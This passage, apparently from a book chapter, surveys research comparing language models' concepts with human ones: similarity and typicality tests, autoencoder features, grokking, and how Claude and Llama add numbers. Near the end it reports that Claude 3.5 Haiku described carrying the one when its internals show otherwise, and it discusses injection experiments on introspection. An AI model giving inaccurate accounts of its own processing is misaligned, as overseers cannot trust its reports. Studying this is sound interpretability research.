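The preeclampsia experiment showed that a model can use an internal representation of a disease, but not whether the model relates that disease to other conditions as a doctor would. To find out how human-like a model's concepts are, researchers have borrowed tests from psychology in which people sort words into categories, judge how similar things are, and say what a word brings to mind.

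### How to compare two arrangements

Take four words: robin, sparrow, penguin and chair. They form six pairs, and people can rate each pair for similarity. A model supplies six numbers of its own if researchers measure how closely its internal states for the two words point in the same direction. Each set of numbers makes up a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every word. The researchers then correlate the two tables across the same pairs:

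agreement = correlation of *H*(*i*, *j*) with *M*(*i*, *j*), over all pairs *i* < *j*

Here *H* contains the human ratings and *M* the model's similarities. With *n* words there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand words give almost half a million. The comparison only measures whether the things people find alike are also alike inside the model, so it doesn't require matching particular neurons with particular ideas.

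People disagree with one another, which limits how closely a model can match their judgements. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) used word pairs on which the correlation between people's ratings is 0.84. A model that scores 0.79 on these pairs is nearly as close to people as they are to each other, but the same score would leave an obvious gap if people's ratings correlated at 0.97.

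### Categories and their best examples

People judge both whether an item belongs to a category and how good an example it is, a quality psychologists call typicality. They class robins and penguins as birds, for example, but consider a robin the better example. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) looked for both kinds of judgement in more than 40 open models, using human data from three classic 1970s studies that covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

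To test whether the models' category boundaries matched people's, the researchers had an algorithm sort each model's internal states for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between clusters and categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, so they recovered much of the human grouping. To test typicality, the researchers measured how close the state for each item, such as "robin" or "penguin", was to the state for its category name, "bird", and correlated the results with people's ratings of how typical each item was. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. BERT, an older and far smaller kind of model, reached 0.60 on boundaries and 0.38 on typicality, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

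Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping the items for efficiency, where lower is better:

*L* = *I* + *D*

*I* measures how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is, and *D* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models favour compression, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them reason flexibly. But the clustering algorithm is designed to keep *D* small. People formed their categories for other purposes, so those categories would almost have to score higher in the same space, whatever the model had learned.

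The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on measuring how typical a bird is by its closeness to the word "bird". The model uses its state for a bare word to predict the text that follows, and its knowledge of which birds are good or bad examples could be somewhere else.

The choice of measure can greatly affect how human-like a model's concepts appear. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed this with Pythia, a family of open models. They collected 400 sentences about each concept and counted a neuron as an "expert" on cats if its activity separated the cat sentences from the others well enough. They treated two concepts as similar if they shared many expert neurons. In the largest model, this measure correlated with people's ratings at 0.79. When the researchers instead compared the final-layer states for single words, the correlation never exceeded 0.25 in any of the models.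 Part of the difference may come from the sentences, because texts about cats and dogs are both likely to mention fur and pets, and neurons that respond to those words would raise the overlap.

The expert neurons also showed some hierarchy. Of those shared by the concepts of dog, cat, horse and cheetah, 42 per cent were also expert neurons for animals in general, compared with at most 8 per cent in the controls.

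Neither group repeated the typicality test with expert neurons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated it with sparse autoencoders, counting two words as similar if they activated many of the same features. Although people can interpret them, these features did slightly worse than ordinary internal states on the boundaries, and their correlations with typicality were around zero. The main results come from a very small model, with 270 million weights.

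### Descriptions and odd ones out

A single word can refer to more than one concept, as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, therefore used descriptions instead. They showed a model example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the internal state from which the model produced its answer. Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24.

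The examples changed the model's answers but had little effect on how it arranged the concepts. Xu and colleagues built a similarity matrix from the model's states after 120 examples and compared it with matrices from shorter prompts. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24.

This arrangement was much closer to the human one than expected from the bare-word results. On a standard set of word pairs, the model's similarities correlated with people's at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The states also predicted how people rated things on particular scales, such as how fast different animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 category-scale pairs. So the model has graded information about the members of a category, even if their closeness to the category's name doesn't show which ones are typical.

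A harder test asked people to pick the odd one out from pictures of three objects. The model's similarities predicted their choices 52.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 67.7 per cent. The model therefore covered 56 per cent of the range between guessing and that limit, compared with 30 per cent for FastText. Xu and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use these states when it writes ordinary text.

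One can also ignore the internal states and ask the model for its judgements. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, put 35,000 questions to each of 77 open models, asking which of two objects was more similar to a third. From the answers they built a map of 128 objects for each model, with similar objects close together. They rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit one built from 4.7 million human choices, and calculated

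*R*² = 1 − (squared distances remaining after the fit) / (total squared spread of the human map)

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a high score. Models with wider layers also scored higher. General ability did not reliably predict scores, since GPT-5.4 scored below some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks.

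Instruction tuning may have improved models' answers more than their concepts. A model that hasn't learned to follow requests will answer some of these questions erratically, and a map built from erratic answers will be poor even if the model's concepts are well organized. Researchers could check this by comparing the same model's internal states before and after tuning.

### The round-trip test

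The most striking evidence of a mismatch comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They drew up 1,628 human concepts and translated each one into an autoencoder feature and back again. Only 0.3 per cent returned to where they started. They treated a concept as a set of tokens and proceeded as follows:

1. Take a concept, such as "begins with s", and list its tokens.
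2. Find the features that are active on at least 70 per cent of those tokens, and choose the one that is active on the fewest tokens overall.
3. List all the tokens that activate the chosen feature.
4. Find the smallest of the human concepts that includes at least 70 per cent of that second list.

A concept passes the test if the last step leads back to it. The researchers ran the test on 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and on average about five concepts passed in each. For another 37.5 per cent of concepts, the last step led to a broader concept, and it never led to a narrower one.

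The list of concepts explains much of this result. Of the 1,628 concepts, 1,101 are three-letter beginnings, such as all tokens that start with "str", and 319 are two-letter beginnings. Only 47 come from lists of words with related meanings, such as weekdays, animals or occupations. Each token also came after two lines of spelling examples, which draw attention to letters. People can pick out words that start with "str" if asked, but they rarely need to, and it is unsurprising that few autoencoders had a feature for them.

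The test also requires a single feature to represent the whole concept, so a concept represented by a group of features, as preeclampsia was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could easily fail. Failure does not show that the model lacks the information. A probe of Gemma's own internal states identified a token's first letter with 95.8 per cent accuracy, but single letters passed the round-trip test only 6 per cent of the time.

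The result also depends on the rule for choosing a feature. In a related test, the researchers had a language model describe each letter's feature in words, then checked whether the description led back to the feature. When they chose the narrowest suitable feature, as in the second step above, 26 per cent of descriptions did, compared with 66 per cent when they chose the feature that matched best overall. In the opposite direction, starting from features in general, 46 per cent of descriptions led back to the original feature. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with the 0.3 per cent, because a language model can describe any set of tokens, while the autoencoder is limited to the features it has.

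Some of the mismatch remains whichever rule is used to choose the feature. Under both rules, only 5 per cent of letters had a closely matching feature. More often, a letter's feature was active on nearly all of its tokens and on many others. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to stand for something like "b near the start". Among the few concepts based on meaning, weekdays and months had their own features, but these mostly lay outside the feature for time. In 60 per cent of such cases neither feature contained the other, compared with 13 per cent for random sets of words of the same size. This is evidence against a human-like hierarchy in the features, although it comes from only eleven pairings of a word list with a larger group.

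Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective to a noun switched off a substantial number of the features that had been active on the noun. This is another departure from human concepts, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features and leave those for "shovel" active. Some of the lost features may have had nothing to do with the noun's meaning. For example, a feature for nouns that come straight after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. But if features for the shovel itself disappear, a list of active features is a poor guide to which concepts the model is using.

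### What text can teach about the senses

A language model may have been trained on descriptions of colours and smells without ever processing an image or a smell. Psychologists call the links between a concept and perception, action or feeling "grounding", and according to some theories these links are part of what a word means. If so, a model that learned only from text should have gaps in its concepts, with the largest gaps where people rely on their senses.

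There is evidence that language models match human judgements less closely when those judgements draw on the senses. In the odd-one-out test, Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. A different team, led by Qihui Xu, compared models with people in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using two large collections of human word ratings, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. These cover properties such as how pleasant a word is and how strongly people experience its meaning through each sense. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports that the study found strong agreement on properties unrelated to sensing and moving, and weaker agreement on sensory and motor ones.

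People blind from birth are a useful comparison for language models. Xu and colleagues note that blind people learn about colour mainly by inference, and that their knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. Nobody concludes from this that they lack a concept of a banana. A gap in one kind of knowledge makes a concept different, and how different depends on how much else relies on that knowledge.

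Studdiford and colleagues found that training on pictures, considered alone, made no difference to how closely models agreed with human judgements. Once they accounted for the models' other properties, it was associated with slightly lower agreement. This suggests that missing sensory experience is not the whole problem, though they tested few models trained on pictures and asked all the questions in words.

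Chlapanis and colleagues studied how 21 models handle abstract words such as "justice" and "adventure", which don't refer to a single visible thing. They repeated an experiment in which people had listed the properties, situations or associations that a word brought to mind. The models listed four properties for each of 293 nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four groups: sensing and moving, feelings and inner states, social life, and associations between words. For "art", the answer "painting" would belong to the first group and "awe" to the second.

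For each of the four groups, the researchers correlated how often people and models drew on it across the 293 words, then averaged the results. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between one group of people and another. In a second experiment with 235 other abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Models mentioned feelings much less than people did and word associations much more. Models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were no closer to the human pattern.

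The gap was much smaller when the researchers named the property and asked for a rating. People had rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to emotion or sound. The best model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and here larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 per cent of the ceiling when rating and 32 per cent when listing. The models evidently have much of the knowledge people draw on, but don't produce it when asked an open question.

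Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the same knowledge inside two Gemma 3 models. For most scales, the best-matching autoencoder feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, though choosing the best of many candidates inflates these correlations. When the researchers amplified the feature for social content, the smaller model listed 14.7 per cent more social properties, so that feature can at least affect the output.

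The listing task may exaggerate how far the concepts differ. Someone who answers "my favourite concert" to the word "art" is drawing on personal experience, and a model could understand art without having a favourite concert. Training the models to behave as assistants may also matter, since versions without that training were moderately closer to people. Studdiford and colleagues found the reverse for similarity judgements. The prompts for the versions without assistant training had to include worked examples, which may have influenced the answers. Even so, the same training may bring a model closer to people on one test of its concepts and take it further away on another.

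### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, found that people very consistently sort events into four classes: likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical. Examples are cooling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire and with yesterday. Telling the classes apart requires some knowledge of how the world works, and a language model has to get that knowledge from text full of fairy tales and reports of unusual events.

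Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the four classes in the internal states of open models. For two classes, such as improbable and impossible, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in class. They recorded the model's state at the full stop of each sentence and averaged the differences:

*v* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Here *h*₁ is the state for the improbable sentence and *h*₂ is the state for the impossible one. To classify a new pair, they scored each state by how strongly it pointed along *v* and labelled the higher-scoring sentence as improbable.

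The new sentences broke different rules from the sentences used to derive *v*. The original impossible events violated physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, while some of the new ones violated biology, such as being born with two wings. The method still worked in models with at least two billion weights. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* reports an accuracy of roughly 85 per cent even for the most similar classes, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

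Lepori and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that the states just reflect how probable a sentence is as text. They used sentences designed to make probability a misleading guide to what is possible. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense made of related words, while replacing "the microscope" with "the traveler" makes the sentence odd but possible. The models systematically assigned higher probabilities to the nonsense, but their internal states reliably distinguished the two kinds of sentence.

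The states also reflected people's doubts. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted, from three such directions, what share of people would call an event possible. Each prediction was for an event they had left out of the fitting. They give these examples for Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal states | Predicted from the sentence's probability |
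|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The percentages come from the fitted statistical model, not from Gemma's output. But the fit could not have worked on new events unless Gemma's states placed five days without sleep between five hours and five years.

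One of the language models also learned these distinctions in roughly the same order as people. During training, its internal states separated nonsense from everything else first, and improbable from impossible events last. Small children similarly tend to call improbable events impossible and learn the difference later.

It is less clear whether the models use these directions. When Lepori and colleagues added five times the relevant direction to the states of two small models, only some continuations changed as intended. One model's suggested treatment for a wound changed from "topical antibiotic" to "smile", but under the setting for nonsense the same model still suggested hitting a ball with a bat. Across all the prompts, the altered text became steadily less probable from the improbable setting to the nonsensical one, but any damage to the states could have this effect. The researchers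 call this evidence preliminary. The states clearly carry information about what can happen, in a form that generalises, but better interventions are needed to show that the models rely on it when they write.

### Words for concepts that people have not named

All these comparisons begin with human words or human judgements. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, that this approach will often fail because models form concepts for which people have no words. They proposed inventing new words for these concepts.

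In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples are prompts that end "Give me a [new word] answer", followed by answers of a certain kind. In an informal early experiment with the small model Gemma-3-4B, every training answer was a single sentence. After training, the new word made the model answer in one sentence.

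The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, the model responded to a request for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer" with a few clipped words: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat. Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that explicitly asking for a one-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, and that "lack" also had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

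The experiment shows that a model can describe a new word's effect on it in terms that seem odd to people but work. It doesn't show that the model already had a nameless concept of terseness, because the researchers supplied the category when they chose the answers, then used training to find numbers that produced it. "Lack" may also work simply because "Give me a lack answer" is broken English, and a clipped request may produce a clipped reply. The researchers could test this with other misplaced nouns, such as "Give me a stone answer".

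The lack of a word for a concept is weak evidence that the concept is alien to people. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, but English speakers have no trouble thinking about it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma, where one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for arranging and sorting. The tokens that activated both were mostly verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing or deleting. No single English word covers that group, but anyone who has edited a document can see what the verbs have in common.

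The feature for "b" is harder to interpret. It doesn't match words that begin with "b", and the other descriptions that Zhang and colleagues tried, including "b near the start", only roughly describe when it is active. The feature could stand for a category that people don't use or be a by-product of how the autoencoder divides up the model's states, and more human labels won't settle which. If it does stand for a concept, the model should treat "getBean" and "bean" alike in some way that affects its output, and suppressing the feature should change its answers about both.

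The same standard applies to typicality. If a model grouped penguins with robins and drew the right conclusions about both, but nothing in it marked the robin as the better example of a bird, it would still have a concept of a bird, but a different one from the human concept. The difference would matter most where people rely on typical cases. For example, someone who hears "a bird flew past the window" doesn't picture a penguin.

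## Adding numbers and months

Comparisons with human judgements show how a model arranges its concepts, but not how it computes with them. Addition is useful for studying the computation because everyone agrees on the right answers and schools teach a standard method for reaching them. Researchers have found that several networks add using methods that schools don't teach.

### Addition on a clock

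Modular arithmetic works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again after 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

In one run, on division with 97 numbers, the network learned its half of the table almost perfectly within a thousand training steps. It showed almost no ability to fill in the other half until about step 100,000, but by about step 1,000,000 it could do so almost perfectly. The researchers called this late change "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz say that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

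In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They studied a one-layer transformer that added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network places each number on several circles, at an angle proportional to the number. If *T* steps make one full turn, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*T*. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does by combining their sines and cosines according to the identities taught in trigonometry, such as

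cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*T*), summed over the periods *T*

There are five periods, from about 2.2 to 8.1. In the real network, some periods count more than others. When *c* is the right answer, it is at the same angle as *a* + *b* on every circle, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some of the wrong ones. On the circle with a period of 8.07, an answer 8 too high is almost one full turn away and scores 0.998. But on the circle with a period of 3.23, the same answer is nearly opposite the right one, and its total over all five circles is only about 1.4.

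Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's scores. Without the contribution of the five circles, the network did no better than chance. When they kept that contribution and removed the rest, its predictions improved.

They could then track how the method developed. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it increasingly used the circles for the pairs it had trained on, as shown by the growing damage to its performance on those pairs when the circles were removed. It still failed on new pairs. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the circular method because it needs smaller weights than a long list of answers.

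The sudden jump in the output therefore came at the end of a gradual change inside the network. For thousands of passes, the network already contained much of a general method, but its answers to new questions didn't show it. This is a problem for the argument from failure. Beckmann and Queloz regard grokking as a model for the highest of their three kinds of understanding, in which a compact rule replaces a collection of memorised facts. But the change doesn't always happen: on a more complicated formula, Power and colleagues' networks only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

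The circular method appears in more than one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same late shift and trigonometry in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures. But all these networks were trained on a single task, whereas a language model has to handle addition along with many other tasks.

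### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues drew attribution graphs of two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model uses two parallel paths to complete "36+59=".

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

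The estimate can be rough because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within 5 of the true sum is close enough for the last digit to identify the sum. A pupil who adds 6 and 9 to make 15 has to carry the 1 into the tens column, and gets 85 if they forget. Nothing on the paths in the graph corresponds to carrying, because the size estimate already uses both whole numbers. The last-digit path is more familiar, since it amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums like the one children learn.

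The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical observations in which a period of about 39 minutes starts at 6 minutes past the hour, so the next number should be 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

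That result shows that Claude has a reusable mechanism for addition and that its output depends on it. This counts against the idea that Claude learned a separate method for each setting, as GPT-4 seems to have done for each common shift of a cipher. But the graph does not show how Claude recognises that a journal reference calls for addition.

### Narrow rules in Llama-3

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found similar pieces, in much larger numbers, when they looked for the neurons behind simple arithmetic in Llama3-8B and three other open models. In their main example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to a property of one of the inputs, such as whether the first number is even. According to the researchers, 158 becomes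 the most likely answer because many such neurons each raise its probability slightly.

About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each of the four basic operations, and 91 per cent of these neurons fitted one of the researchers' types of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. One would expect a partial drop like this if several rules support each answer.

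Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb, and contrast it with both memorising sums and following an algorithm. On problems the model got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules was not the cause, because more neurons applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong.

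There was also no sign of grokking. In copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers published from throughout its training, the rules built up gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic from early on, and no general method later replaced them.

The comparison with school arithmetic is a little unfair, because Llama3-8B reads 226 as a single token. A pupil who saw each number up to 1,000 as one symbol couldn't add column by column either. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Queloz and Beckmann think a collection of simple rules can amount to understanding, but a more immediate question is whether the rules are as unconnected as the word "bag" suggests.

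### Six months after August

Researchers can find a plane in language models' internal states where the names of the 12 months appear in order around a circle, with December next to January. Since Nanda and colleagues' network added numbers by rotating around circles, a language model might plausibly find the month six months after August by moving six steps around the circle of months.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that to add six months to August, Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

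The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months by moving around a circle. Feucht and colleagues asked about every month and every gap from one to twenty-four months, 288 questions in all. The model was always right when the month's number and the gap added up to 12 or less, as in three months after June, but only 55 per cent of the time when the sum was higher. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other, so a model that moved around the circle should answer both kinds of question equally well.

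The researchers then found that the model brings the month and the gap together at the last token of the question and combines them in the MLP of layer 18, a little over halfway through the network. A probe can't reliably find the answer's place on the circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

A failed probe is weak evidence, so the main support comes from swapping states between questions. For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained a small set of directions, *R*, that captured the result of the calculation. They could then replace only that part of the state *h* in one prompt with the corresponding part of the state *h*′ from another:

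*h* + *R*​*R*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

For swaps between two tasks, they used the directions for both.

If the model computes 14 on the way to "February", the internal state that represents 14 should also work in a plain sum. The researchers took the state from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into unrelated questions about months. The model then tended to answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers comparable month questions correctly. The researchers also inserted the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, where the predicted answer was 14. In over 60 per cent of these opposite swaps, the output was the predicted number or that number plus 100, and no swap produced a month. The extra 100 may appear because sums about months are small and do not require the model to record the hundreds.

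The second kind of swap also gave different results for questions with the same answer. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the inserted states produced different numbers. If the model had already been working with positions on a circle of 12, the numbers would have been the same.

When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model gave the wrong answer, but inserting its state into a plain addition problem could still produce the correct sum, 30 (10 + 20). Across such mistakes, this intervention recovered the right sum 63 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model had often done the addition and then failed to turn the result into a month.

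### How the model singles out 14

Llama-3.1-8B does use circles to represent the sum, but they are not circles of months. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit numbers written in base 10. The same kind of score that Nanda and colleagues found shows how such circles can pick out a number. Suppose that the sum is 14 and that four of the circles count equally. Each entry is then cos(2π(14 − *c*)/*T*):

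| Candidate *c* | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 or 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 12 or 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 4 or 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.31 |

For a sum of 14, the circle with a period of 2 records only that the sum is even, and the circles for 5 and 10 narrow it down to numbers that end in 4. The circle for 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24. It can't separate 14 from 34, which is one full turn away, but a circle with a period of 50 could. The low score for 2 is the most informative, because February is the second month, and 2 and 14 would be the same point on a circle with a period of 12.

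The table also shows why a model might use the short periods. On the circle for 20, the wrong answers 13 and 15 score 0.95, almost as much as 14, but on the circle for 2 they score far lower than 14. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in layer 18 that track whether the sum is odd or even. When they switched off just those two neurons, the model's probabilities spread from the right answer to its neighbours.

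These two neurons belong to a group of 28, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 because their contributions lie largely along the directions that hold the result of a plain sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP cut it only to 86 per cent, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers.

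Each of the 28 neurons looks like a narrow rule on its own. One responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, because its period is 10. But the neurons fall into groups by period, and each group's contributions add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the group's circle. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows on the circles for 2, 5, 10 and 20 all point towards 22. So at least some of the narrow rules in Llama's arithmetic are parts of one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues' description of single neurons can be accurate even if the neurons together are more than a collection of separate rules.

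To test whether the model uses these circles for months, the researchers located them with probes trained only on plain addition. They then changed the positions on the circles during questions about months, weekdays and hours. Moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer to "what is four months after March?" from July to June. These changes generally shifted the output towards the intended answer, but only after the researchers enlarged the new values tenfold. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it is therefore uncertain how much the circles normally influence the output. The swaps between tasks are stronger evidence because they used states from ordinary prompts.

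### The structure that the computation uses

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle, a shape well suited to adding months, but it does the addition somewhere else. The model may still use the circle to convert 14 into February, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse, or to answer other questions, such as which months are close together. The shape of a representation is a reason to suspect a particular computation, but an intervention is needed to test that suspicion. Two systems that both place December next to January may still work out dates by quite different methods.

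In another respect, the result favours the view that the model has a concept of addition. Kumar and colleagues worried that a network might count bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. Llama-3.1-8B instead uses largely the same few neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, although only for one step of the task.

The evidence comes from one model with eight billion weights, and Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards. The weekday results are also inconsistent, because some interventions worked best with Monday as 5 and others with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

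### Claude's account of its own addition

Anthropic's researchers also had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, answering in one word so that it couldn't write out any steps, and then asked how it had got the answer. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, for the rough size and the last digits.

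Claude's explanation accurately describes how people add on paper. Claude learned to produce such descriptions from texts in which people explain their arithmetic, and it learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. That training didn't require the explanation to match the process Claude uses to add. A model can have one ability without the other, just as being able to define a rhyme scheme doesn't guarantee being able to write one.

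People's explanations of themselves aren't very reliable either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research going back to Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, which found that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Even people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from its familiarity rather than from access to the memory. So if someone gives a false account of how they added two numbers, that doesn't show they lack the concept of addition.

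Still, a pupil who says she carried the one usually did, because her teacher explained the method in words and she followed it step by step. People's reports are least accurate for processes that don't involve such steps, like recognising a face. Claude described steps in its report even though it had no chance to follow written ones.

### Experiments on introspection

A false report about addition leaves open whether models can ever report correctly on what is happening inside them. One can't find out just by talking to a model, since its training data is full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

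- It is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- That dependence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written and could read back.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state before or while it reports it, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

Claude's account of carrying the one fails the first condition. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey planted states in the model so that the correct report would be known. For example, he subtracted the model's activity on an ordinary prompt from its activity on one in capital letters, then added the difference to its activity during a conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of test, in which a researcher tells the model that he or she can inject "thoughts"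 into its mind, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

In the example with capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. The injected state had not yet affected the text in a way the model could have noticed by reading it. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that other details in their reports, such as how intense the thought felt, may be invented.

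In a second experiment, which used a more natural kind of question, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's output. The model's later answer described the word as an accident. When he had also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal states, the answer described the word as intentional. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on those states, not only on the text, and altering them easily made the account false.

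Singh and colleagues doubt that results of this kind show a model monitoring itself. In Lindsey's test, something unusual happened in every trial with an injected state, so a model that only detected something unusual would do just as well. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without direct intervention on its internal states. Four open models frequently reported these as injections too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two.

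They raise a related objection to a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from the models' own states. Simple classifiers given only the input, before the model had processed it, predicted some of these labels at least as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues made other labels arbitrary, so they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

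A model could correctly report that the planted concept was shouting even if it noticed only that something was odd, because the planted state also makes words about shouting more likely. Such a model would meet Lindsey's first three conditions but perhaps not the fourth, for which he claims only indirect evidence. Singh and colleagues could not run their control on the Claude models, so it is unknown whether those models would pass it.

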